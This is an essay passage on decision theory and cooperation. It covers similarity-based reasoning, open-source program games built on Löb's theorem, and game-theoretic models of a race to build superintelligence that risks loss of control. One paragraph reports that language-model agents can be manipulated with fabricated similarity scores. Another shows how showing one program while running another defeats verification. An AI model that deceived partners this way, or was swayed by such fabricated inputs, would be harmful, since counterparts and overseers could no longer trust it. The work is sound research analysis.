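There is a reasonable objection to the second and third conditions, though how the players form their beliefs does affect whether they are right to expect a match. Suppose Alice and Bob use entirely different methods and evidence but happen to arrive at the same beliefs, including the belief that they share both their beliefs and their decision theory. If they now apply the same decision theory, it seems that they should cooperate, however they formed those beliefs. The objection is right about what Alice should do given what she believes.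 But if Bob would have kept his belief in the connection even if Alice had lost hers, the connection is weaker than she thinks.

### Who is right about the correlation?

Two careful players may estimate the connection differently, with nothing to show which of them is right. Suppose Alice and Bob can each see the other's program, but the programs are too complex to run in full before deciding. Alice notices structural similarities and puts the match probability at 0.8, while Bob gives more weight to the differences and puts it at 0.6. If the threshold for cooperating is 0.71, Alice cooperates and Bob defects, so she gets nothing and he gets 5.

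Players can correct ordinary errors by comparing their predictions with what happens. This is harder for predictions about what another player would have done if one's own choice had been different, because each player makes only one choice. If Bob's program defects, he will never learn what Alice's would have returned had his cooperated. If the programs are deterministic, one of the two cases is logically impossible, so the question may not have a well-defined answer. Two agents can therefore learn to predict actual events equally well and still disagree about what would have happened otherwise.

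Such disagreements can persist. Suppose Alice considers adopting a rule that would make cooperation easier, but rejects it because her methods suggest that Bob would respond badly. Bob's methods suggest that he would have responded well. Because Alice never adopts the rule, they can't test either prediction, and they may miss the same opportunity the next time they meet.

Discussion may help, but Bob still has to judge what Alice's words imply about how her program would behave in cases that may never arise. Agents could instead try an unexpected choice now and then, which can reveal an opportunity to cooperate, but an experimental defection can also destroy existing cooperation. In some cases, proofs about each other's programs can replace these judgements, as long as both players agree to rely on them. Competition might also eliminate agents whose estimates make them miss too many gains,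 though nobody has shown that this pressure would be strong enough to make agents' estimates converge.

Exact copies avoid the problem, and it is less serious where players can observe many similar pairs. If a thousand comparable pairs have played and, whether a player cooperated or defected, the other made the same choice 90 per cent of the time, Alice and Bob have a common starting point. They must still agree on which pairs are comparable, and there may be hardly any for a rare decision between two unusual players, such as rival governments choosing whether to build a new weapon.

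### Pretending to be alike

A player gains most by seeming to be alike and then defecting. Suppose that among players who look alike, a fraction f are impostors who always defect and the rest are true copies of one another. Each copy expects a payoff of 3(1 − f) if all the copies cooperate and 1 if they all defect, so with these payoffs, cooperation is worthwhile for the copies as long as fewer than two thirds of the players are impostors.

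But an impostor gets 5 from each cooperator it meets and 1 from each fellow impostor, or 5 − 4f on average, which is more than the copies get for any value of f. If players tend to adopt whatever strategy has been most successful, impostors will multiply until cooperation is no longer worthwhile. FDT agents did well in Topper's simulation partly because, although their signals were often wrong, no defector could deliberately disguise itself as one of them.

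Kundu and colleagues warn that people could use fabricated similarity scores to manipulate AI agents, and advise against relying on scores that nobody can verify. Some of the language models they tested cooperated even when told that a score had been computed from random coin tosses. Even an accurate high score can be of little use, because two agents may agree on 95 per cent of questions about science or morals and still differ on whether to exploit a trusting partner.

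In the equilibrium that Oesterheld and colleagues describe, a principal gains nothing by pretending to be similar, because the similarity score compares the policies that will make the decision. If a principal makes its policy more exploitative, it also makes the policy look more different from the other player's. A score based on a player's answers to other questions does not prevent pretence, since an impostor can answer as a cooperator would and still defect in the game itself.

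## Players who can read each other's programs

A player who can read the program that will choose for the other player no longer has to estimate how alike the two of them are. Game theorists study this situation in open-source games, also called program games. Each player submits a computer program, which receives the other program's source code as input and returns a single act. The programs need not be ordinary software. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, also consider companies that read each other's bylaws.

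A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same. It is a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs instead of acts, which matters because each player's act can then depend on the program the other submits. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, though Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had studied the same setting in the 1980s.

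### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players who submit CliqueBot get 3 each. If one of them switches to a different program, the other's CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. CliqueBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

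This cooperation is fragile. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make both defect. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues note in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard wrote his version in BASIC, while McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory. Their programs would have defected against each other even though they were based on the same idea. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but two programs would still cooperate only if their programmers had anticipated each other.

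A more flexible program might run the other's code to see what it does. If both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither program finishes. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, avoids this by having each program occasionally act without simulating the other. Suppose each program cooperates without simulating one time in ten and otherwise copies what the other did in the simulation. The chain of simulations then ends after ten runs on average, and both programs cooperate. A program that always defects against this one gets 5 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise, or 1.4 on average, so a player would do worse by switching to it.

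Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, consider programs that simulate each other more practical than ones that search for proofs. A program that uses simulation also responds in the same way to any two programs that behave alike, even if their code differs. But the original design does not work in general for three or more players. The paper extends the design and shows that, without a shared source of random numbers, simulation still cannot support every outcome that comparing source code can.

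### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues described a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects if there is none. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Peano Arithmetic can describe programs and proofs by coding them as numbers. As long as it proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

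When FairBot meets another FairBot, both cooperate, though this result is much less obvious. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which might seem to create an endless regress. Both proof searches succeed because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Löb's theorem says that if a proof system such as Peano Arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then it can prove S. If we write □S for "S is provable", a proof of □S → S guarantees a proof of S. Even a sound system therefore cannot prove □S → S for every S. When S is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, the theorem implies that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

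Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The proof that both are true has four steps.

1. The first program's code implies that if B is provable, A is true. The second program's code implies that if A is provable, B is true.
2. If the combined statement "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable separately.
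3. It follows that if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true. Peano Arithmetic can carry out this reasoning itself, because it relies only on the two programs' code.
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic therefore proves "A and B". Both searches find the proofs they need, and both programs cooperate.

Löb's theorem avoids the regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. For programs like these, Critch and colleagues give the sentence Ψ as "if this sentence is provable, then both programs will cooperate". Suppose Ψ is provable. The proof system can then also prove that Ψ is provable, and from these two facts it can prove that both programs will cooperate. The programs find this proof and cooperate. So if Ψ is provable, both programs cooperate. This is Ψ itself, so we have proved Ψ, and both programs therefore cooperate.

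Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and even with some that use different axioms. Two FairBots are also in equilibrium. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so no program can get 5 against it, and the most any program can get is 3.

### What PrudentBot adds

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could defect and get 5 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a mistake and compare CooperateBot to a cold virus. A person with a cold would rather stay at home than go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and make that person much sicker, but almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, but nobody thinks we should cooperate in return by infecting our friends.

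PrudentBot therefore cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot meets both conditions. The first condition would not be enough on its own. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a program considers only what can be proved about how the other program behaves towards it, and it provably cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

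The second check requires a slightly stronger proof system. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot will cooperate. Confirming that no such proof exists requires knowing that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, which Peano Arithmetic cannot prove, by Gödel's theorem. PrudentBot therefore runs the second check in Peano Arithmetic with an added axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. With this axiom, PrudentBot also cooperates with copies of itself.

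The table gives the payoff to the program in each row when it meets the program in each column.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot and DefectBot in every column, but this depends on which opponents the table includes. DefectBot would do better than PrudentBot against a program that cooperates only with DefectBot. Since a program can base its move on any feature of its opponent's code, no program is best against all opponents. Barasz and colleagues looked for a weaker sense in which PrudentBot might be optimal and did not find one.

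### Programs that must stop searching

FairBot's search has no limit, so no real computer could run it. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. He used it to show that two FairBots that search only proofs of up to k characters will cooperate if k is large enough. The result also covers two different programs, provided that each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and searches longer proofs when the other program is longer.

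Critch and colleagues call the bounded FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and compare it with CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. When k is large, two DUPOCs cooperate and two CUPODs defect, even though CUPOD seems more trusting. In each case, Löb's theorem guarantees a proof of the statement the programs are trying to prove, and finding the proof makes the statement true. When the researchers asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do, around 95 per cent wrongly expected them to find no proof and defect.

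CUPOD can be exploited if its limit on proof length is too low. If it searches only proofs of up to ten characters, it cannot find even the simple proof that DefectBot will defect, so it cooperates and gets 0. DUPOC is safer because it defects whenever it fails to find a proof of cooperation, but this means it also defects against cooperative programs whose code is too complicated for it to analyse.

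Critch and his co-authors could not settle what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settles the question with a symmetry argument. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DUPOC's code produces CUPOD. In the paper's proof system, the same swap turns any proof into another proof of equal length, so the two programs must choose opposite acts. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues checked this and their other results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies proofs.

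They also built a bounded PrudentBot, but whether it cooperates with itself is still unknown. For its second check, it must prove that another program's search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation will fail. The shortest proof that a search of k characters fails may be longer than k characters, and whether it is depends on an open problem in logic. If the proof is short enough, bounded PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with DUPOC. If not, the extra check makes it defect against both, and it misses the cooperation that DUPOC achieves.

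Computing time is another obstacle. A program that looks for a proof by trying every string of characters in alphabetical order needs time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that programs can try likely proofs first, and that two DUPOCs given the right proof at the start would finish in a fraction of a second. But that proof has to fit both programs' code, so supplying it works best when the programmers have already coordinated. Levine lists the size of k needed for cooperation as an open problem.

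### Searching for both answers at once

FairBot would also cooperate with everyone if its axioms turned out to be inconsistent, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including the statement that DefectBot will cooperate. *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) describes a program that avoids this. It goes through the proofs of Peano Arithmetic one by one and acts as soon as it finds a proof of either "I should cooperate" or "I should defect". If the axioms were inconsistent, its action would depend on which proof came first.

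The programmer has to define "should". In this version, the program should cooperate if there is a proof that the other will cooperate, and should defect if a proof of the other's defection comes before any proof of its own. With these conditions, the program cooperates with itself and with CooperateBot, and defects against DefectBot. The proof that it cooperates with itself again uses Löb's theorem.

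The author found the two conditions by having a computer try many possibilities, and admits having no rationale for them. The program runs forever if it finds neither proof, whereas a bounded FairBot always halts. The result shows that this kind of cooperation does not require defection to be the default, but it is not yet a theory of when a program should cooperate.

### What a causal reasoner would submit

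Readable code also lets a causal reasoner cooperate. Suppose Ann follows CDT and expects Bob to submit FairBot. Bob's program will read whatever she submits, so her choice causally affects what it does. She will get 1 if she submits DefectBot, because Bob's program will defect, and 3 if she submits FairBot, because both programs will cooperate. Under CDT she therefore submits FairBot, and she needs no logical counterfactuals to make that choice.

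She does not have to be sure which program Bob will submit. Suppose she thinks he will submit FairBot with probability f, CooperateBot with probability c and DefectBot otherwise. Submitting FairBot instead of DefectBot gains her 2 if Bob submits FairBot, loses her 2 if he submits CooperateBot and makes no difference if he submits DefectBot. FairBot is therefore better than DefectBot whenever f is greater than c. PrudentBot is better than DefectBot whenever f is above zero.

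CDT gives different advice once the programs are running. Critch imagines two FairBots in separate rooms, about to print their answers at the same moment. What one prints can't affect what the other prints, so a causal reasoner who judged only the printing would prefer "defect". Critch answers that no program can print "defect" while FairBot prints "cooperate" against it. A causal theorist can accept this and keep CDT, because the code had its effect earlier, when the other program read it. CDT then recommends submitting a program that will print "cooperate", even though it would not recommend printing "cooperate" when the time comes. Similarly, it recommends that an agent who is about to be copied rewrite itself first.

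The cooperation of two FairBots is therefore weaker support for FDT than it may seem. Barasz and colleagues say that their results lend support to some of the intuitions behind superrationality, and the results do show that cooperation in a one-shot dilemma can be stable and safe from exploitation. But this cooperation depends largely on the players' access to each other's code, which Hofstadter's players and the twins of earlier sections lack. If Ann and her twin each had to submit a program that the other's program could not read, her choice would have no effect on her twin's, and under CDT she should submit DefectBot. Updateless CDT, which defects against an unseen twin, would also cooperate when the programs are readable, because the agent's decision rule then causally affects what the other program does.

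FDT still has an advantage over CDT when an agent cannot choose its program before the other program reads it. If FairBot reads the code of an agent that decides by CDT at the last moment, it finds no proof that the agent will cooperate, so both defect and the agent gets 1. An FDT agent treats FairBot's proof as depending on its own output, so it cooperates and gets 3, if FairBot can follow its reasoning. Topper calls this costless commitment, because the agent doesn't need an opportunity to bind itself first.

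### When the code is not the code that runs

All of this assumes that players run the programs they show. If Ann could show Bob FairBot and secretly run DefectBot, Bob's program would cooperate and she would get 5. Duclaux and colleagues consider players who can always replace their programs with ones that act differently but look the same to the other player. They prove that if these players do not randomise, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Testing a program is not enough to prevent this, because a player can change how its program behaves in any situation the tests leave out.

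Software can in principle meet this condition, but people and institutions would find it much harder. A government can publish its rules without showing that it will follow them. Barasz and colleagues think governments and companies may resemble the programs in their paper more than individual people do, but they do not consider it straightforward to apply their work even to governments and companies.

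Partial information is sometimes enough for cooperation, as with the similarity scores in the previous section. Duclaux and colleagues simulated games with eight programs, each of which was given only probabilities for which of the eight it was facing. A program cooperated if it was likely enough to be facing one it would cooperate with. When the required probability was 80 per cent, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome if the information removed 47 per cent or less of the uncertainty about the other program. At 48 per cent, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. When programs required certainty, only complete information was enough. The exact thresholds depend on these eight programs and on how the researchers blurred the information, and the change was less sharp when they made the opposite assumption about the open problem in logic.

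### Several equilibria remain

Even perfectly readable code does not guarantee cooperation. If Bob submits DefectBot, no program can get Ann more than 1, so two DefectBots are also in equilibrium. Other equilibria favor one player. For example, Ann's program could always cooperate while Bob's defects a third of the time, with each program set to defect if the other's code differs at all from a specified text. Ann would then average 2 and Bob about 3.67. Neither could gain by submitting a different program, because doing so would yield at most 1.

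Some evidence suggests that cooperative programs would spread if players could learn from experience. In another simulation by Duclaux and colleagues, with the same eight programs and fully readable code, programs became more common when they scored above average. Every population that started from a random mix ended in full cooperation, and 97.5 per cent did when two more programs were added. DUPOC mattered most, since it was the only program that both players used, at least some of the time, in every fully cooperative equilibrium among the original eight. But two rivals who each submit one program, once, have no such history to learn from, so each still has to judge what the other will submit.

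## Arms races: when similar rivals should hold back

Two governments deciding whether to build a weapon can't inspect each other's reasoning the way programs can read each other's source code, so each has to guess what the other will do. If they are in the same position and reason in much the same way, the theories that recommend cooperation between twins may also recommend that both governments hold back. How similar they must be depends on what the weapon costs, what a government would gain by building it, and how likely it is to destroy the side that builds it.

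### A weapons race

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, starts with a simple example based on nuclear weapons. A country loses 1 by building them. If only one country builds, it takes 2 from its rival. If both build, there is a standoff in which each loses 1 and neither takes anything.

| Weapons race | Refrain | Build |
|---|---|---|
| **Refrain** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
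| **Build** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

Building leaves a country better off by 1 whatever its rival does, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. CDT recommends building, but two causal reasoners each get −1 when they could have had 0 by both refraining. For a country that takes its likeness to its rival into account, refraining yields 3 less than building if the choices differ and 1 more if they match. By the match-probability formula, it should refrain only if the probability of a match exceeds 3/4. That means its rival must be more than 50 percentage points likelier to refrain if it refrains than if it builds.

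The match probability needed to justify holding back depends on the weapon. If building costs c and a lone builder takes t from its rival, where t is larger than c, the threshold is 1 − c/(2t). For a weapon that wins little more than it costs, this is close to one half. For a weapon that costs 1 and takes 10, it is 0.95. Similarity is therefore least useful against cheap, decisive weapons, which a country would most want its rival not to have.

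### A race that can destroy the winner

Many people describe the race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as another Prisoner's Dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI companies, and others apply it to the United States and China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country a few months behind might never catch up, so any arms-control agreement would be extremely unstable. The August 2026 essay objects that this overlooks the danger to the winner, which may lose control of the superintelligence it has built.

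In the essay's model, q is the chance that the winning side loses control. This section uses m for the match probability to avoid confusion with q. If the winner keeps control, it gains W and the other side loses W. If it loses control, there is a catastrophe and each side loses D. If both sides build, each is equally likely to win, and if neither builds, nothing happens. The last two columns of the table give payoffs in units of W and assume that a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good (D = 9W).

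| Outcome for one side | Expected payoff | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause (R) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone (T) | (1 − q)W − qD | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both build (P) | −qD | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| It pauses alone (S) | −(1 − q)W − qD | −1.40 | −2.60 |

Building alone is better than a shared pause when (1 − q)W is greater than qD, which means when

q < W / (W + D).

Below this boundary, the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Above it, the race is a Stag Hunt, in which a side should pause if it expects its rival to pause, but build if it expects its rival to build, because pausing alone gives up the prize without removing the danger. When D = 9W, the boundary is 10 per cent. The commentator Hunter Ash claimed that deterrence cannot work here unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", but the boundary is that high only if a catastrophe is no worse than victory is good. Dario Amodei,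 who heads Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10 per cent or more.

The essay sets FDT aside in a footnote, but its payoffs are enough to work out what likeness would add. A player who counts it should pause when

m > 2(1 − q)W / [2(1 − q)W + qD].

A causal reasoner instead needs to know how likely its rival is to pause regardless of what the reasoner does. With D = 9W, the requirements are as follows.

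| Chance of catastrophe | Game | A causal reasoner pauses if its rival's chance of pausing is above | A player who counts likeness pauses if m is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Prisoner's Dilemma | never pauses | 0.96 |
| 5% | Prisoner's Dilemma | never pauses | 0.81 |
| 15% | Stag Hunt | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 20% | Stag Hunt | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 50% | Stag Hunt | 0.11 | 0.18 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma region, only the rivals' similarity could justify a pause in this model. The required match probability is 2/3 at the region's boundary, whatever the values of W and D, and rises towards 1 as the danger shrinks. This is reasonable, since a shared pause achieves little when there is little danger to avoid.

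Above the boundary, two causal reasoners can also pause if each trusts the other enough to do the same. When q is 11 per cent, just above the boundary, each must be about 90 per cent sure that the other will pause. Likeness can make pausing easier. A player who takes it into account can pause on weaker grounds, as the row for 15 per cent shows. A causal reasoner can also treat its own inclination as a sample. If a government finds that it would pause if its rival did, a similar rival probably feels the same. CDT allows this belief because it is about the rival's present state of mind. But likeness can also discourage pausing, as in the button game that Hofstadter described, because a government that notices its own fear has reason to expect fear in its rival. Once q passes 18 per cent, pausing is the better bet even if the rival is equally likely to build or pause, so likeness hardly matters.

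All this assumes that both sides see the same danger. Suppose one government puts the chance of catastrophe at 15 per cent and the other at 5 per cent. If the second reasons causally, it will build whatever the first does, so the first should build as well. One optimistic government is therefore enough to turn a Stag Hunt into a race. The disagreement also weakens any argument for cooperation based on the governments' similarity, because if their estimates of the main risk differ threefold, they are not reasoning from the same inputs.

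The sizes of W and D are also open to dispute. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a leader who expects superintelligence to save them from dying of old age has a great deal to gain by hurrying, which raises both W and the boundary. The commenter also pointed out that losing may not be so bad if the winner shares most of the loser's values. This doesn't move the boundary, but it makes a race less harmful to both sides, so a player needs a higher match probability to justify a pause. If the loser loses only half of W, the required match probability at q = 5% rises from 0.81 to 0.87.

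A more doubtful assumption is that q is the same whether one side builds or both do, since a lone builder can take its time. If a lone builder faces a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe but two racers face 15 per cent, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the required match probability falls from 0.81 to 0.58 because a shared pause now prevents a much more dangerous race.

### How much safety to give up

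*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses how competition increases the danger. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

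Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all the others choose s and one team cuts its own safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than a rival's winning, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has made its own project riskier, at a cost of ε/n. The two balance when

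s = µ / (en),

which is the Nash equilibrium, or complete safety if µ is at least en. With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, the figure is 80 per cent.

Teams that are certain to choose alike would instead choose complete safety. Each wins one time in n whatever level they all choose, so cutting safety doesn't improve any team's chance of winning. Each team's expected payoff is s × [1 − e(n − 1)/n], which is highest at s = 1. In the two-team example, complete safety raises each team's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.5.

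Armstrong and his co-authors do not consider partial likeness, but we can add it using the copying model of Kundu and colleagues, where each team makes the same change as the other with probability b. In the two-team example, the equilibrium level of safety becomes 1/[2(1 − b)]. It is one half when b is 0, two thirds when b is 1/4, and complete once b reaches 1/2. Moderate likeness may do no good in a game with only two acts, but it helps here because safety comes in degrees and each team can give up a little less of it.

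If each team learns its own capability, the chance that the two-team race ends in disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, and it is also 67 per cent if every team learns everyone's capability. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a close rival must take risks to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues treat this as an example of an information hazard. But when enmity is low and capability adds little to a team's chance of winning, full openness can be safer than letting each team know only its own capability.

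When players reason alike, information is harmful for a different reason. A team that knows it is behind and a team that knows it is ahead are running the same procedure on different inputs, so neither can assume that the other will choose as it does. Whether a theory updates on its observations therefore matters here, although it didn't against an exact twin. An updateless team would choose the policy that was best before anyone knew who was ahead, which is complete safety at every level of capability, and would keep to it after learning that it was losing. A team that takes its weakness as given and looks for the best act from there would cut corners on safety.

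Armstrong and colleagues recommend more ordinary remedies. Rivals can build trust, share technology or merge, which lowers enmity and usually makes the race safer. They can also agree to move away from the Nash equilibrium when it is especially dangerous.

### Sharing the prize

A 2023 proposal applies logical decision theory to the heads of two rival laboratories, here called Alice and Bob. Under the proposal, each should slow down to make a safe result more likely, and whoever wins should tell their superintelligence to serve a mixture of both people's aims. The weight on the loser's aims depends on how likely the loser was to have built a safe superintelligence too, and to have kept the same bargain. The winner's superintelligence works out both probabilities. Alice may be able to fool Bob today, but she can't expect to fool a superintelligence that later examines what she did and what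 she would have done if she had won.

The proposal helps in a Prisoner's Dilemma such as the following, which uses invented numbers. Suppose a laboratory that races has a 60 per cent chance of producing a safe AI if it wins, and one that goes slowly has a 90 per cent chance. Alice values a future devoted to her aims at 1, and values both a catastrophe and a future devoted to Bob's aims at 0. If both go slowly and the winner takes everything, she can expect 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If she races while Bob goes slowly and this gives her a 90 per cent chance of winning, she can expect 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If both race, each can expect 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

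Now suppose that both go slowly and the winner shares equally. If half the future is worth exactly half as much to Alice as all of it, she still expects 0.45 and is still tempted to race. But if half the future is worth 0.8 to her, perhaps because half a universe could satisfy most of her wishes, she expects 0.72 and loses by racing. Sharing alone removes the temptation only if she values half the future at more than 0.6. If she values it at less, the threat of getting nothing if Bob wins is too weak to deter her, because racing makes Bob unlikely to win.

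Even a causal reasoner has some reason to behave well, because Bob's AI can later read the traces of what Alice does now. But once Alice has won, she gains nothing by giving half away, just as the hitchhiker gains nothing by paying after reaching the city. She will share only if she chooses policies as an updateless or FDT agent does, or if she built the promise into her AI while others could still check it.

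The proposal acknowledges that a laboratory certain of building a safe AI at any speed has no reason to slow down, since its rival has little to offer it. Another difficulty is that Alice has to decide whether to slow down years before any superintelligence can confirm that Bob is sincere. A board or a government may also overrule her on what her company's AI does. The proposal requires the mixture of aims to resist threats, so that nobody can gain a larger share by adopting hostile aims, but it does not explain how to construct such a mixture. Deciding how to weigh the two sets of aims is itself a bargaining problem.

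### Are real rivals alike enough?

The companies racing to build superintelligence resemble one another. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published their views on regulation within five weeks, and had reached the same diagnosis and very similar remedies. Two weeks later, more than 1,200 employees of these and other laboratories signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

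This is weaker evidence than it seems. The rivals were responding to the same events, and an FDT reasoner counts only the part of a correlation that comes from shared reasoning. They also agreed on what governments should do, not on whether to stop building voluntarily. There too they acted alike, since all three carried on. If rivals share the reasoning "keep going until the others are bound", their choices match perfectly and they all race, just as two identical causal reasoners do.

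Governments are less alike than companies. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (September 2026) observed that the United States and China each see the other as the problem. Their positions also differ. According to Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. A leading country and a trailing one are like Armstrong's teams once they know their capabilities, so even identical reasoning could lead one to propose a pause and the other to refuse it.

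These two governments have arrived at the same restraint in parallel in one case. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon, as China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) recounts. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* adds that the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Each had already decided on the policy for its own, perhaps similar, reasons. A government has good reason to keep machines away from its nuclear launch decisions even if its rival does not. The case therefore shows that rivals can reason their way to the same rule when each prefers that rule whatever the other does. This differs from a Prisoner's Dilemma, where by definition each side does better by not holding back, whatever the other does.

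Another objection is that governments decide by committee, but whether this matters depends on the voting rule. In the weapons race, suppose that each member of the rival's committee would independently match this country's choice nine times in ten. If refraining takes a unanimous vote, a committee of six will refrain 53 per cent of the time when this country does, and almost never when it builds. That is just enough to make refraining worthwhile for this country. With seven members, the figure falls to 48 per cent, which is too low. Under majority rule, however, a committee of three would match this country's choice 97 per cent of the time, because a single dissenter is outvoted. Committees can therefore make a government's choice either more or less predictable, though members' errors are seldom independent, as these figures assume.

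Rivals also see some of each other's moves. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, this removes the usual reason to take their similarity into account. Once a country has watched its rival pause, its own choice gives it no further evidence about the rival, so it should build under both CDT and evidential decision theory. Only a country that follows a policy of answering restraint with restraint will pause, and the rival must have expected this when it went first. In a Stag Hunt, taking turns solves the problem because the second country prefers to pause once it sees the first do so, and neither needs to know how the other thinks. Real races last for years, so each side can also answer small steps with small steps, as in a repeated game. This stops working near the end if the last step gives one side a lead that the other can never punish.

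Secrecy undoes much of that, because if a country can announce a pause and secretly keep building, its rival has only the announcement to go on. The argument from likeness does apply here, since a government that is tempted to cheat should expect a similar rival to be tempted too. Two governments that took this seriously might both refrain from cheating, but if neither took it seriously, each would have good reason to suspect the other.

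Nobody has measured how likely two governments or companies are to match each other in a decision like this. The thresholds of 0.75 and 0.81 are for the probability that a rival makes the same choice as a player, whichever choice the player makes, and agreement in speeches and open letters is far from enough to establish that. A government would be rash to disarm on the grounds that its rival thinks as it does.

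### Restraint without likeness

Several writers argue for restraint without assuming that rivals are similar. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states are informed and want above all to survive. They argue that these same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. A rival that sees such an advantage coming may attack the project before it is finished. An AI able to defeat any army would also threaten its makers' survival if they lost control of it, and a race leaves less time to prevent that loss of control. Even a controlled superintelligence would give whoever commanded it enormous power over their own country, which undermines the case for racing on behalf of democracy.

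Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, or Stag Hunt. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their table gives a lone racer 0 and its rival 2, which would make restraint best whatever the rival did. Their argument fits if these two payoffs are swapped, so that the lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. A causal reasoner should then hold back if its rival is more than one ninth likely to do so. The figures are only illustrative, but they show how little trust is needed when a race is bad enough for everyone.

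The same paper gives an example in which a rational state would race. The United States believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so building is safer. This treats the 20 per cent as independent of the American decision. If Chinese restraint were more likely given American restraint, and the figure fell below 10 per cent as a result, holding back would be better. A treaty, an inspection regime or a visible first step could have that effect. So could similarity between the two states' reasoning, but only under decision theories that count it, which causal decision theory does not.

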